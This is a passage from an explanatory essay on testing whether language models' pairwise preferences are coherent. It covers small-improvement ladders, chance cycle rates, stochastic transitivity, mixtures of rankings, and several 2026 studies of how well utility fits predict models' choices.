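Forced choice is still common. Chawla and colleagues used it for all seven of their open-weight models. *Aspect-wise Pairwise Tournaments for Test-Time Selection* (2026) uses an AI judge to choose between candidate solutions to a problem, but lets the judge answer that it has no preference, because forcing a choice between two equally correct or incorrect solutions adds noise. The judge sees each pair in both orders, and if its answers disagree, the method picks a winner at random. A tournament needs a winner, but in a coherence test a random pick would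 add back the noise that the no-preference option was meant to remove.

### The small-improvement test

A tester can also look for a lack of preference without relying on what the chooser reports. Suppose the chooser has no settled preference between A and B. The tester improves A slightly to make A+, and checks that the chooser prefers A+ to A. If the chooser was indifferent between A and B, they should also prefer A+ to B. If they don't, they were not indifferent.

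In *The possibility of parity* (2002), the philosopher Ruth Chang used this argument to show that two things can be comparable even if neither is better and they aren't equal. She asks whether Mozart or Michelangelo was more creative. *Parity of Value* (2007) starts from the judgment that neither man seems more creative than the other. A slightly more creative Mozart would surely surpass the real one, but he still wouldn't clearly surpass Michelangelo, so the two men weren't equally creative.

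Hare (2010) applies the same idea to preferences and calls an attitude of this kind "insensitive to mild sweetening". He considers a chooser who prefers the improved options A+ to A and B+ to B, but has no preference between A+ and B or between A and B+. If she had slightly preferred B to A, improving A might only have made up the difference, so that she didn't prefer A+ to B. But she would then clearly prefer B+ to A, which is why improving both options is a useful check.

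The test doesn't identify which relation holds between A and B. Chang says such options are "on a par", a fourth relation besides better, worse and equal. Nicolas Espinoza argues in *The small improvement argument* (2008) that the result may instead reflect vagueness in words like "better than". A coherence test doesn't have to settle this dispute if the chooser would decline to swap A and B in either direction.

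A more serious problem is that the claim that A+ should beat B if A and B are equal relies on transitivity, which a coherence test can't take for granted. Someone might be indifferent between A and B, indifferent between A+ and B, and still prefer A+ to A. This person would be incoherent, but would make the same forced choices as someone who lacks a preference between A and B. We can tell the two apart by offering them exchanges.

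| Question | Chooser with a gap | Incoherent chooser |
|---|---|---|
| A+ or A? | A+ | A+ |
| A or B? | Either | Either |
| A+ or B? | Either | Either |
| Give up A+ for B? | Declines | Accepts |
| Give up B for A? | Declines | Accepts |

The incoherent chooser can start with A+ and end up with A, which she likes less.

The size of the improvement also matters. Suppose a small improvement to A raises a model's chance of picking it over B from 50% to 55%. A tester would need nearly 1,600 independent answers to each question to have an 80% chance of detecting this change at the usual 5% significance level. With only 20, she could easily miss it. A large improvement is easier to detect, but it may make A beat B even if the chooser couldn't rank the original options. The tester can learn more by improving A in several steps. If the chooser valued A and B equally, it should favor A after the first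 noticeable step, whereas a chooser that couldn't rank them may remain undecided for several steps.

### Improving options one step at a time

Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, tested language models with series of this kind, which they call ladders. They took statements about the world from the *Utility Engineering* study, on topics such as personal finances and US politics. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 then wrote three weaker and three stronger versions of each statement by varying one property. Its instructions asked for changes in quality, not quantity, such as a better generator instead of five generators.

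GPT-5.5 then checked 146 ladders, and 100 passed. A ladder passed if GPT-5.5 chose the higher step in at least 95% of pairwise questions, restored the intended order in all seven shuffled versions, and did not find strong evidence that most steps also changed some other property.

Each model compared every step of a ladder with the same 30 statements from outside it. Ajayi and colleagues asked each question 20 times, ten in each order, and recorded how often the model chose the ladder statement. Each pairing of a ladder with a comparison statement gave a curve with seven points, one for each step, which should never fall if the model valued the improvements consistently. The 100 ladders and 30 comparison statements produced 3,000 curves for each of 16 model configurations, some of which were the same model with and without reasoning.

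When models compared two steps of the same ladder, they chose the higher one 97.3% of the time on average. But an average of only 59.5% of their curves never fell. That share ranged from 10.1% for GLM-4.5 Base, a model without chatbot training, to 80.1% for Opus 4.6 with reasoning. The table covers the six models that took the test both ways.

| Model | Curves that never fall, without reasoning | With reasoning |
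|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |
| Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 71.9% | 74.0% |
| GLM-4.5 Hybrid | 79.5% | 70.7% |

Reasoning helped the GPT-5.4 models most, and Nano with reasoning did better than the full GPT-5.4 without it. But the gains were small for Opus and Nemotron, and GLM-4.5 Hybrid did worse with reasoning, so the benefit may not extend to other model families. The newest models tested date from around March 2026, and later ones may behave differently.

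### What a falling curve shows

A fall in the curve can reveal incoherence. Suppose a model always chooses step 4 over a comparison statement, always chooses the statement over step 5, and prefers step 5 to step 4. If these are strict preferences, they form a cycle. But a curve can also fall without a cycle, or pass the test even though the model ignored every improvement. The table assumes that the model prefers each higher step to the lower ones when it compares them directly. As before, 15 answers out of 20 count as a strict preference.

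| Share of answers for the ladder statement | Never falls? | Coherent if close splits are ties? | Coherent if close splits are gaps? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 at every step | Yes | No | Yes |
| 1.00 at every step | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Between 0.90 and 1.00, with one small fall | No | Yes | Yes |
| 1.00 up to step 4, then 0.00 | No | No | No |
| Rises steadily from 0.10 to 0.90 | Yes | No | Yes |

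A flat curve at 0.50 passes the test even though the improvements have had no effect. Ajayi and colleagues give the example of a curve that rises from 0.10 to 0.90 but fails because it dips from 0.50 to 0.48. The experiment has 20 answers per point, so the smallest possible fall is 0.05, and a single changed answer can make a curve fail.

The steady rise in the last row looks like the answers of an ideal chooser. But if we code close splits as indifference, she is indifferent between the comparison statement and several steps that she ranks against each other, which is incoherent. Ladders therefore give testers a good reason not to code close splits this way.

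The difference in scores between GLM-4.5 Base and the other models is also hard to interpret. The researchers calculated GLM-4.5 Base's answers from the probabilities of the two labels, but recorded the other models' choices at temperature zero, where a model picks its most probable answer. A model at temperature zero will often repeat the same answer, so neighbouring points on its curve can easily be equal. Probabilities are almost never exactly equal, so even a tiny dip in GLM-4.5 Base's curve counts as a fall. This may partly explain its low score, especially as 87.4% of its curves had a statistically significant upward trend.

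Ajayi and colleagues knew that their measure was strict and also reported others. Across all configurations, 77.2% of curves had a significant upward trend. The curves were also close to the best-fitting curve that moves in only one direction, with an average fit of 0.932 out of 1. Many failures are therefore probably dips in a curve that otherwise follows the ladder. They also defined a count of falls too large to be explained by sampling error, but didn't include it in their main results. For a coherence test, it would be more useful to count how often a model clearly prefers a lower step to a statement but clearly prefers that same statement to a higher step.

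Some dips may arise because the model orders the steps differently from the ladder. The 97.3% average includes easy comparisons, such as step 1 with step 7. Only six of the 21 pairs in a ladder are neighbours, so if all the errors involved neighbours, models would get about 9% of those comparisons wrong. The audit was also lenient about whether each step changed only one property. Of the 146 ladders, only nine passed that check outright, while 115 were inconclusive and went on to the other checks.

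Scores also varied by subject. For statements about life and species, 89% of curves never fell, compared with 43% for religion and 39% for personal freedom, averaged over the models with reasoning. Ajayi and colleagues suggest that the models reproduce disagreements in their training data. But there was only one ladder about religion and three about personal freedom, so these results may reflect the particular ladders more than the subjects.

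### Why were Opus 4.6's curves so flat?

Opus 4.6 had the highest share of curves that never fell, but its average curves were notably flat. Only 58.0% of them had a significant upward trend with reasoning and 63.5% without, the two lowest figures in the experiment. The model chose the higher of two steps more than 98% of the time, so it wasn't confused about the ladders.

One explanation is incomparability. If Opus couldn't rank a ladder statement against something very different, a small improvement to the statement might not help, and we would expect many curves to stay near 0.50. At temperature zero, a curve could stay there if the model always picked whichever option came first, because it would always choose the ladder statement in one order and never in the other. A tester could check for this by looking at the two orders separately.

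But Ajayi and colleagues report that models usually made decisive choices, with shares near 0 or 1. Averaging can hide this. If half the curves stay at 0 and half at 1, the average is a flat 0.50. Opus may therefore have had clear preferences that seven steps were too few to reverse. Someone who would rather save a life than receive any ordinary pay rise will give the same answer for all seven sizes. She is insensitive to the improvement only in that comparison, and she is coherent.

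Another result supports this. The researchers fitted a model that predicted each choice from the step and the comparison statement, then shuffled the steps so that only the comparison statement could help. For Opus, when given one choice for the ladder statement and one against it, the shuffled model ranked them correctly about 76% of the time, compared with an average of 66% across configurations. No other model had a higher figure. The comparison statement therefore seems to have mattered unusually much to Opus's choices.

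This doesn't rule out fixed refusals. Opus might reject any statement on certain subjects, however much the ladder improved it. It might also have declined to answer some questions. The researchers dropped any response they couldn't read as A or B, so these refusals wouldn't appear in the curves.

The most likely explanation on this evidence is that the other statement often decided the choice regardless of the step, but this is inferred from averages. A tester could check it by extending the ladders, because a much larger improvement should eventually change an ordinary preference but not a refusal to choose anything on that subject. Offering "neither" as an answer and asking about swaps in both directions would then show whether any remaining flat curves came from options that Opus couldn't rank.

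## When is an observed cycle only noise, or a mixture of rankings?

A model can choose A over B, B over C and C over A without having cyclic preferences. It might rank the three options and sometimes answer against its ranking, or use different rankings at different times. A tester can often tell these cases apart by asking each question many times, because each explanation limits how often the model can choose each option.

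### How many cycles would chance produce?

If a model answers at random, a quarter of triples will be cyclic on average. Asking about each pair 21 times and recording the majority answer doesn't reduce this, because the majority is as random as a single answer. A tester should therefore expect many cycles among options that the model has no preference between.

Jahan, Iqbal and Ray Choudhury (2026), in *LFQA-HP-1M*, had three models judge which of two long answers to a question was better. Each judge made every comparison three times at temperature zero, and the majority verdict counted. GPT-4o's choices violated transitivity in 4.7% of cases, Llama 4 Scout's in 12.2% and Gemini 2.5 Flash's in 15.3%.

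All three rates are below a quarter, but a quarter may be the wrong baseline. Jahan and colleagues call a triple untestable if, for example, the judge has already chosen B over both A and C, because no third choice could then complete a cycle. They don't state whether their rates include untestable triples. If the rates exclude them, a judge answering at random would produce cycles in half of the remaining triples.

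Small random errors can explain rates like these. Suppose a judge ranks three answers in the order A, B, C but gets each comparison wrong with probability e, independently of the others. It produces a cycle if it errs only on A against C, or only on the other two pairs. The probability of a cycle is therefore e(1 − e)² + e²(1 − e) = e(1 − e). An error rate of 5% makes 4.75% of triples cyclic, close to GPT-4o's rate. If the published rates cover all triples, error rates of about 14% and 19% would match the other two judges.

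A preference for one position can also create cycles. If a judge always picks the first answer, and the pairs are "A or B", "B or C" and "C or A", its choices form a cycle. If the last pair is "A or C" instead, the same judge looks transitive. Swapping the positions of the answers lowered accuracy by about two percentage points for Gemini and Llama but barely changed it for GPT-4o. The judges with more cycles were also more sensitive to position, though three judges are too few to establish a link.

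A low cycle rate doesn't show good judgment either. A judge that always chose the longer answer would never produce a cycle among answers of different lengths. When GPT-4o disagreed with the human choice, it picked the longer answer in 248 of 419 cases.

### One ranking with random errors

In 1927, the psychologist Louis Thurstone proposed a model in which each option has a score, but the chooser perceives the scores with random error. She picks whichever option looks better at that moment, so she makes most of her mistakes between options with similar scores.

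The Bradley–Terry model is similar but has a simpler formula. Each option has a positive strength, and the probability of choosing A over B is A's strength divided by the sum of the two strengths. If A, B and C have strengths of 4, 2 and 1, the chooser picks A over B two-thirds of the time, B over C two-thirds of the time, and A over C four-fifths of the time.

We can test such models without estimating scores by using stochastic transitivity, which applies transitivity to probabilities. Suppose a model chooses A over B 80% of the time and B over C 60% of the time. The three standard conditions set different minimums for how often the model must choose A over C.

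| Condition | How often the model must choose A over C | In this example |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | At least half the time | 50% |
| Moderate | At least as often as the less frequent of the other two choices | 60% |
| Strong | At least as often as the more frequent of the other two choices | 80% |

If the tester records each majority as a strict preference and each exact tie as indifference, weak stochastic transitivity holds exactly when the record is transitive. For options with no known payoffs, the record therefore meets the coherence criterion exactly when weak stochastic transitivity holds. The other two conditions can fail even when the majority answers form a perfect ranking.

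*Is Complexity the Problem?* (2026) matches each condition to a type of utility model. The strong condition corresponds to models, such as Bradley–Terry, in which the probability of choosing an option rises with its own score, falls with the other option's score, and depends on nothing else. The score gap between A and C is the sum of the gaps between A and B and between B and C, so A against C should be the easiest comparison.

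### What strong stochastic transitivity rules out

In a random utility model, each option has a randomly varying score, and the chooser picks the option whose score is higher at the time. Chawla and colleagues write that "All random utility models" satisfy strong stochastic transitivity. This is true under their definition, which requires the random errors in the options' scores to be drawn independently from the same distribution, but the usual definition doesn't require this.

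For example, suppose A is always worth 2 and B is always worth 1, while C is worth −1 with probability 0.6 and 3 with probability 0.4. The chooser always picks A over B, and she picks B over C 60% of the time. Strong stochastic transitivity would require her to always pick A over C, but she does so only 60% of the time, because C is worth 3 the other 40%. The three scores are independent, and A has the highest average and C the lowest. The condition fails only because C's score varies more than the others.

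The correction matters for *Utility Engineering*, whose version of Thurstone's model gives each option its own variance as well as its own average score. A violation of moderate stochastic transitivity would refute this model, but a violation of strong stochastic transitivity would not. In the model, the reliability of a choice increases with the gap between the two average scores divided by the options' combined spread, which is the square root of the sum of their variances. If A is preferred to B and B to C, the gap between A and C is the sum of the other two gaps, while the combined spread of A and C is at most the sum of the other two spreads. The choice of A over C therefore can't be less reliable than both of the other choices.

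### Mixtures of rankings

A model might instead have several rankings and answer each question using one chosen at random. Each ranking is transitive, but the majority answers can still form a cycle. Suppose the model uses the rankings ABC, BCA and CAB equally often. A ranks above B in the first and third, B above C in the first and second, and C above A in the second and third. The model will therefore choose A over B, B over C, and C over A two-thirds of the time each.

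No mixture can produce a stronger cycle than this. A ranking can include at most two of the preferences A over B, B over C and C over A, since all three would form a cycle. Averaged over the rankings in a mixture, the probabilities of the three choices therefore add up to at most 2, a limit known as the triangle inequality. Every ranking must also include at least one of the three preferences, so the total is at least 1.

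| A over B | B over C | C over A | Total | Do the majority answers form a cycle? | Could a mixture produce them? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 | 2 | Yes | Yes |
| 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 2.1 | Yes | No |
| 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.45 | 2.35 | No | No |
| 2/3 | 2/3 | 1/5 | 1.53 | No | Yes |

A mixture of rankings can't produce the third row, even though the model has a clear majority ranking. If 95% of the rankings in a mixture put A above B and 95% put B above C, at least 90% must do both, and so also put A above C. The mixture would then choose A over C at least 90% of the time, but the model does so only 55% of the time.

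The last row comes from the Bradley–Terry model with strengths of 4, 2 and 1. It passes because every random utility model is also a mixture of rankings. Each random draw of the scores puts the options in some order, so we can describe the chooser as drawing a ranking at random. One ranking with random errors, in Thurstone's sense, is therefore a special kind of mixture, and a tester who rejects all mixtures also rejects that explanation.

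With up to five options, the answers fit some mixture exactly when every triple satisfies the triangle inequality. With six or more, they must also meet further conditions. For any number of options, each ranking can include at most n − 1 of the n preferences in a cycle, so a mixture must produce at least one of those preferences no more than (n − 1)/n of the time. For a cycle of seven options, the limit is 6/7, or about 86%.

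We can apply this to GPT-OSS 20B's choices among the athlete, the executive and the old woman. Chawla and colleagues describe the model as strongly selecting the old woman over the athlete. If it did so 95% of the time, for example, a mixture could explain the cycle only if the model made the other two choices in the cycle less than 53% of the time on average.

Sampling error makes weak violations hard to detect. If the three true probabilities are 0.7 each, their sum is 2.1, which exceeds the limit of 2 by 0.1. A tester would need about 250 answers to each question for that excess to be twice its standard error. With 20 answers each, a mixture of rankings with all three probabilities at 2/3 could easily produce the same counts.

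### Fitting utilities to a model's choices

*Utility Engineering* reached the most optimistic conclusion about how well language models' preferences fit one ranking. It asked 23 models to choose between descriptions of the world from a list of 500, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property. It then fitted a score and a variance to each description.

Larger models fitted better and made more decisive choices, and the chance of a cycle in a random triple fell below 1% for the largest. Mazeika and colleagues concluded that models develop coherent values as they grow. They use "coherent" to mean complete and transitive, which differs from its meaning in the coherence criterion.

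The low cycle rate is evidence of order. If a model answered decisively but without any ranking, we would expect cycles in about a quarter of triples. But a good fit doesn't show that the preferences are coherent. Suppose a model chooses among 150 options that form 50 groups of three. It ranks the groups consistently, but its preferences within each group form a cycle. Every option belongs to a cycle of strict preferences, and each of the 50 cycles is a separate violation of coherence. Yet only 150 of the 11,175 pairs are within a group. Even if the fitted ranking got all of those pairs wrong, it would predict 98.7% of the choices, and fewer than one triple in 10,000 would be a cycle.

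The choice of options also affects the score. A varied list contains many easy comparisons, and cycles are more likely among options of similar value. A tester who wants to find cycles should compare options that are close in value, because random triples rarely contain cycles.

A poor fit doesn't show incoherence either. A model that can't rank many of the options but must choose between them may choose arbitrarily. Its choices will then be hard to predict, even if the few preferences it has are coherent. A perfect fit to a ranking only rules out cycles. When the options have known payoffs, a chooser with a perfect ranking can still suffer a sure loss, like the one who put (1, 1) above both (3, 0) and (0, 3).

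Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, repeated the fitting procedure with seven newer models. The options concerned saving the lives of people of different religions or nationalities, saving different animals, or adopting different political policies. They fitted a ranking for each model on each of these four subjects, then used it to predict the model's choices on held-out pairs. Accuracy averaged 94.4% over the 28 fits and was never below 88.9%.

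Some of these predictions were easy because many options named the same group with different numbers of lives saved, and models nearly always preferred to save more. Accuracy still averaged 92.1% for the policies, which had no such numbers.

Zhou and Ackerman then tested whether the models would work harder for outcomes they ranked highly. They told each model it was in a writing competition and that if it won, a sponsor would fund a particular outcome. In each pair of prompts, one outcome came from the top third of the model's ranking and the other from the bottom third. A panel of three AI judges compared the two pieces of writing without knowing which outcome went with which piece.

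| Comparison | How often the first piece won |
|---|---|
| High-ranked outcome against low-ranked outcome | 51.2% |
| Instruction to make a great effort against no such instruction | 76.8% |
| "World-class" writer against "skilled" writer | 61.2% |
| Harmful outcome against no outcome | 40.5% |

The first result is indistinguishable from chance, with a 95% confidence interval of 48.7% to 53.6%. Neither larger differences in fitted utility nor letting the models reason before writing essays improved it. The other comparisons show that the models could vary the quality of their work and that the judges could detect the difference. A utility fit can therefore predict a model's pairwise choices very well without predicting what the model will work to bring about.

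### Seven models that fit no single noisy ranking

Chawla and colleagues directly tested whether one noisy ranking could explain a model's choices. Besides the moral dilemmas, they had seven open-weight models compare jokes by humour, US cities by population, and radioactive isotopes by half-life.

They first ordered the items by how often the model chose each one overall. For every triple, they measured how far the model's rate of choosing the top item over the bottom one fell below what strong stochastic transitivity requires. Some shortfall occurs by chance, so they simulated 1,000 sets of answers from a chooser who has one ranking and becomes more reliable as the gap between two items grows. In nearly every case, the model's average shortfall was significantly larger than the simulated ones.

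The models might have followed a different ranking for each wording of the question, so the researchers repeated the test separately for each wording and presentation order. The excess remained for every model and task, but its size varied a lot. OLMo 3 7B's average excess on the moral dilemmas was about nine percentage points, while Qwen 3.6 35B's on the city populations was only 0.02, which is statistically significant but too small to matter much.

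These results rule out a single ranking with independent and identically distributed errors, subject to an approximation in the simulations, which use the difference between two items' overall win rates in place of the difference between their scores. The approximation works best when the scores are close together. The results don't rule out a single ranking in which some items have more variable scores. They also don't show how often the majority answers form a cycle, because a model can fall short of the strong condition without one. This happens, for example, if it chooses A over B and B over C 90% of the time, but A over C only 80% of the time.

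Chawla and colleagues next fitted a mixture of up to five rankings, each with Bradley–Terry errors and its own probability of a random answer. They summarised each fit by its effective number of rankings, which is 2 if a model uses two rankings equally and closer to 1 if it mostly uses one.

| Model | Moral dilemmas | City populations |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 14B | 4.89 | 2.99 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 3.86 | 2.18 |
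| Qwen 3.6 35B | 2.85 | 1.11 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 2.81 | 3.03 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 2.43 | 4.86 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.93 | 1.00 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The fit for Qwen 2.5 on the moral dilemmas converged poorly, so its results are less reliable. The highest figures are also uncertain, because in tests on simulated data the method recovered up to four rankings well but did worse with five.

To check that the extra rankings weren't just fitting noise, the researchers predicted choices on pairs left out of the fit. In most cases, the mixture predicted these choices at least as well as a single Bradley–Terry ranking. It helped most on the moral dilemmas and half-lives, and little or not at all on the jokes and populations.

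But the mixture doesn't explain every failure. In eight of the 28 combinations of model and task, including Gemma 4's choices in the moral dilemmas, the fitted mixture used only one ranking, even though the earlier test had rejected a single noisy ranking there too.

The rankings in a mixture also needn't represent different values. A city's population is a matter of fact, yet four of the seven models had an effective number above 2 on that task. DeepSeek-R1 put Denver third in two of its rankings and 41st in the most common one, although Denver is the 19th largest US city. Chawla and colleagues call this structured confusion. The model seems to make one of several specific mistakes about Denver rather than weigh cities in different ways.

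Even on moral questions, a model's answers may not come from a small set of distinct rankings. Suppose its choices always depend on both youth and social status, but the weight on youth varies slightly from one answer to the next. The scores of all the children then rise and fall together. Chawla and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't distinguish such correlated errors from several distinct rankings.

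### Sixty sets of moral choices

Wasson and colleagues tested the majority order and the mixture as separate explanations. They used six groups of seven moral violations, from the most to the least severe, and showed five models every pair within each group in both orders. This gave 60 sets of 21 choice probabilities. They read the probabilities directly from the models, so there was no sampling error.

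They asked whether each set fitted a single majority ranking, whether the model followed that ranking at least 90% of the time on every pair, and whether the set fitted any mixture of rankings. The triangle inequality isn't enough to test for a mixture with seven options, so they used a linear program to look for weights on all 5,040 possible rankings that would reproduce the 21 probabilities.

| Model | Sets tested | Majority ranking | Ranking followed at least 90% of the time | Mixture |
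|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 12 | 10 | 6 | 5 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 12 | 9 | 0 | 5 |
| Llama 4, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok 4.1 Fast | 36 | 17 | 2 | 3 |
| All five | 60 | 36 (60%) | 8 (13%) | 13 (22%) |

With seven options, 60% of sets had a majority ranking, far more than chance would produce. But the other 40% each contained at least one cycle, and few of the rankings were decisive. DeepSeek often had a majority ranking but never followed it at least 90% of the time on every pair.

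The low pass rate for mixtures is harder to interpret. A model that chose A over B and B over C 99% of the time, and A over C 90% of the time, would fail because the three probabilities around the cycle add up to 2.08, which is over the limit of 2. Most people would call such a model highly consistent. With exact probabilities, even a small excess counts as a failure, and the published results record only whether each set passed. They show that mixtures rarely fit exactly, but not how close the failing sets came.

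The models also answered without reasoning first. Wasson and colleagues leave open whether reasoning would make the choices more orderly. The ladder experiments suggest it might help some models but not others.

Presentation order made a large difference. Reversing it changed whether a model had a majority ranking in eight of the 30 combinations of model and severity group. In 26 of the 30, it changed either the ranking or which triples violated transitivity. In one group, Grok put physical harm first when the pairs appeared in one order and second to last in the other.

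### Rankings that appear only after averaging

Wasson and colleagues then averaged each model's 12 sets of probabilities. With the averaged probabilities, four of the five models had a majority ranking and fitted a mixture of rankings. The four majority rankings were almost identical, with physical harm ranked as the worst violation and disloyalty as the least bad. Gemini's average fitted a mixture although none of its 12 separate sets did. For GPT-5.2, DeepSeek and Grok, the ranking from the averaged probabilities matched none of the rankings from the separate sets.

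Averaging can turn failures into a pass because it lets opposite errors cancel out.

| Set of answers | A over B | B over C | A over C | Could a mixture produce it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | No |
| Second | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | No |
| Average | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | Yes |

If two sets of answers each fit a mixture of rankings, their average does too, because we can combine the two mixtures into one. But averaging sets that don't fit a mixture can produce one that does. A tester who pools answers before checking for a mixture therefore makes the test easier to pass.

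Averaging sets of probabilities can create or destroy a majority ranking. In an example from Wasson and colleagues, one set has probabilities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.9 for the three choices in the table, which gives the ranking ABC. Another has 0.2, 0.9 and 0, which gives BCA. Their averages are 0.55, 0.75 and 0.45, so the majority answers form a cycle that neither set contains.

Averaging over the two presentation orders can also hide position bias. If a model always picks the first option, its average is 50% on every pair. It then passes every test of stochastic transitivity and fits a mixture of rankings, even though its choices depend only on the order of the options.

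The average ranking, which Wasson and colleagues call an artifact, could also reflect a real tendency. If a model has a weak general concern about physical harm, along with odd reactions to particular vignettes, averaging will remove the odd reactions and leave the concern. This is plausible because people had rated the physical harms in the vignettes as worse than the acts of disloyalty in every severity group. Even then, the average wouldn't show that any set of choices the model actually made was coherent, and a user sees the model's answer to only one version of the question.

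### Why the two studies seem to disagree

Chawla and colleagues found that mixtures of rankings often predict choices better than a single ranking, while Wasson and colleagues found that mixtures usually fail to fit choices exactly. These findings are compatible because predicting better than a single ranking is much easier than fitting exactly.

Suppose a model makes each choice in a three-item cycle 70% of the time. The best Bradley–Terry fit predicts 50% for each pair, with a squared error of 0.04 per pair. A mixture of rankings can get as close as 2/3 for each pair, which reduces the squared error to about 0.001, but no mixture can match the model's true probabilities exactly.

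Pooling answers across wordings and presentation orders may also have favoured mixtures in the study by Chawla and colleagues. They separated the wordings and orders when testing for a single noisy ranking, but the mixture they fitted had no term for either. If each version of the prompt brought out a different ranking, the pooled answers would be a real mixture. Wasson and colleagues used one wording and tested each order separately, so their data contained no such mixture.

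The studies also differed in their models and items, and some of the models in the earlier comparison reasoned before answering. Neither study shows whether mixtures would pass or fail on the other's data. A tester could find out by running the exact test on sampled answers, one prompt at a time, allowing for sampling error.

### Is a model with several rankings coherent?

If a model answers from several coherent rankings, whether the model as a whole is coherent depends on how long it keeps to one ranking.

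The model that uses ABC, BCA and CAB equally often might draw one ranking at the start of a conversation and keep it. It will then pay to move up that ranking at most twice, so a trader in that conversation can't lead it around the cycle. If it draws a new ranking for every answer, the trader can keep offering the next option around the cycle for a penny, and the model will accept two-thirds of the time. After 300 offers it will have paid about £2 on average and will still hold one of the same three options.

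The trader can take money from the model even without a majority cycle. If the model picks one of two opposite rankings at random for each choice, it chooses each option half the time in every pair. The record of majorities then shows no preferences, so the model passes the coherence criterion. But it will still pay for half of the swaps it is offered, in either direction, and 300 offers will cost it about £1.50. This loss doesn't appear in the record because the record leaves out the individual decisions to pay.

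A tester could instead record only the preferences that all the rankings share. That record is always coherent, because each ranking is a complete and transitive extension of it. For ABC and ACB, it would contain a preference for A over B and for A over C, but no preference between B and C. For ABC, BCA and CAB, it would be empty. Treating the model like a committee that acts only when it is unanimous is a reasonable way to build a safe trading policy from the rankings, but it doesn't describe a model that acts on whichever ranking it draws.

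The tester can't observe the rankings directly, but she can approximate this record by ignoring close splits. If a mixture of rankings over seven options produced the answers, the preferences the model expresses more than 6/7 of the time can't form a cycle. With 50 options, she would need a threshold of 98% for the same guarantee.

To find out how long a model keeps to a ranking, the tester has to ask about all three pairs in one conversation, because both kinds of model give the same answers in separate ones. The answers of the model with three equally common rankings will form a cycle in a third of conversations if it draws a new ranking for each question, and in none if it keeps to one throughout. A language model has no memory of a conversation beyond its text, so it can keep to a ranking only if something in the text, such as its reasoning or earlier answers, leads it back to the same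 one. A model that is consistent within a conversation may therefore become inconsistent when its earlier answers are no longer in the prompt.
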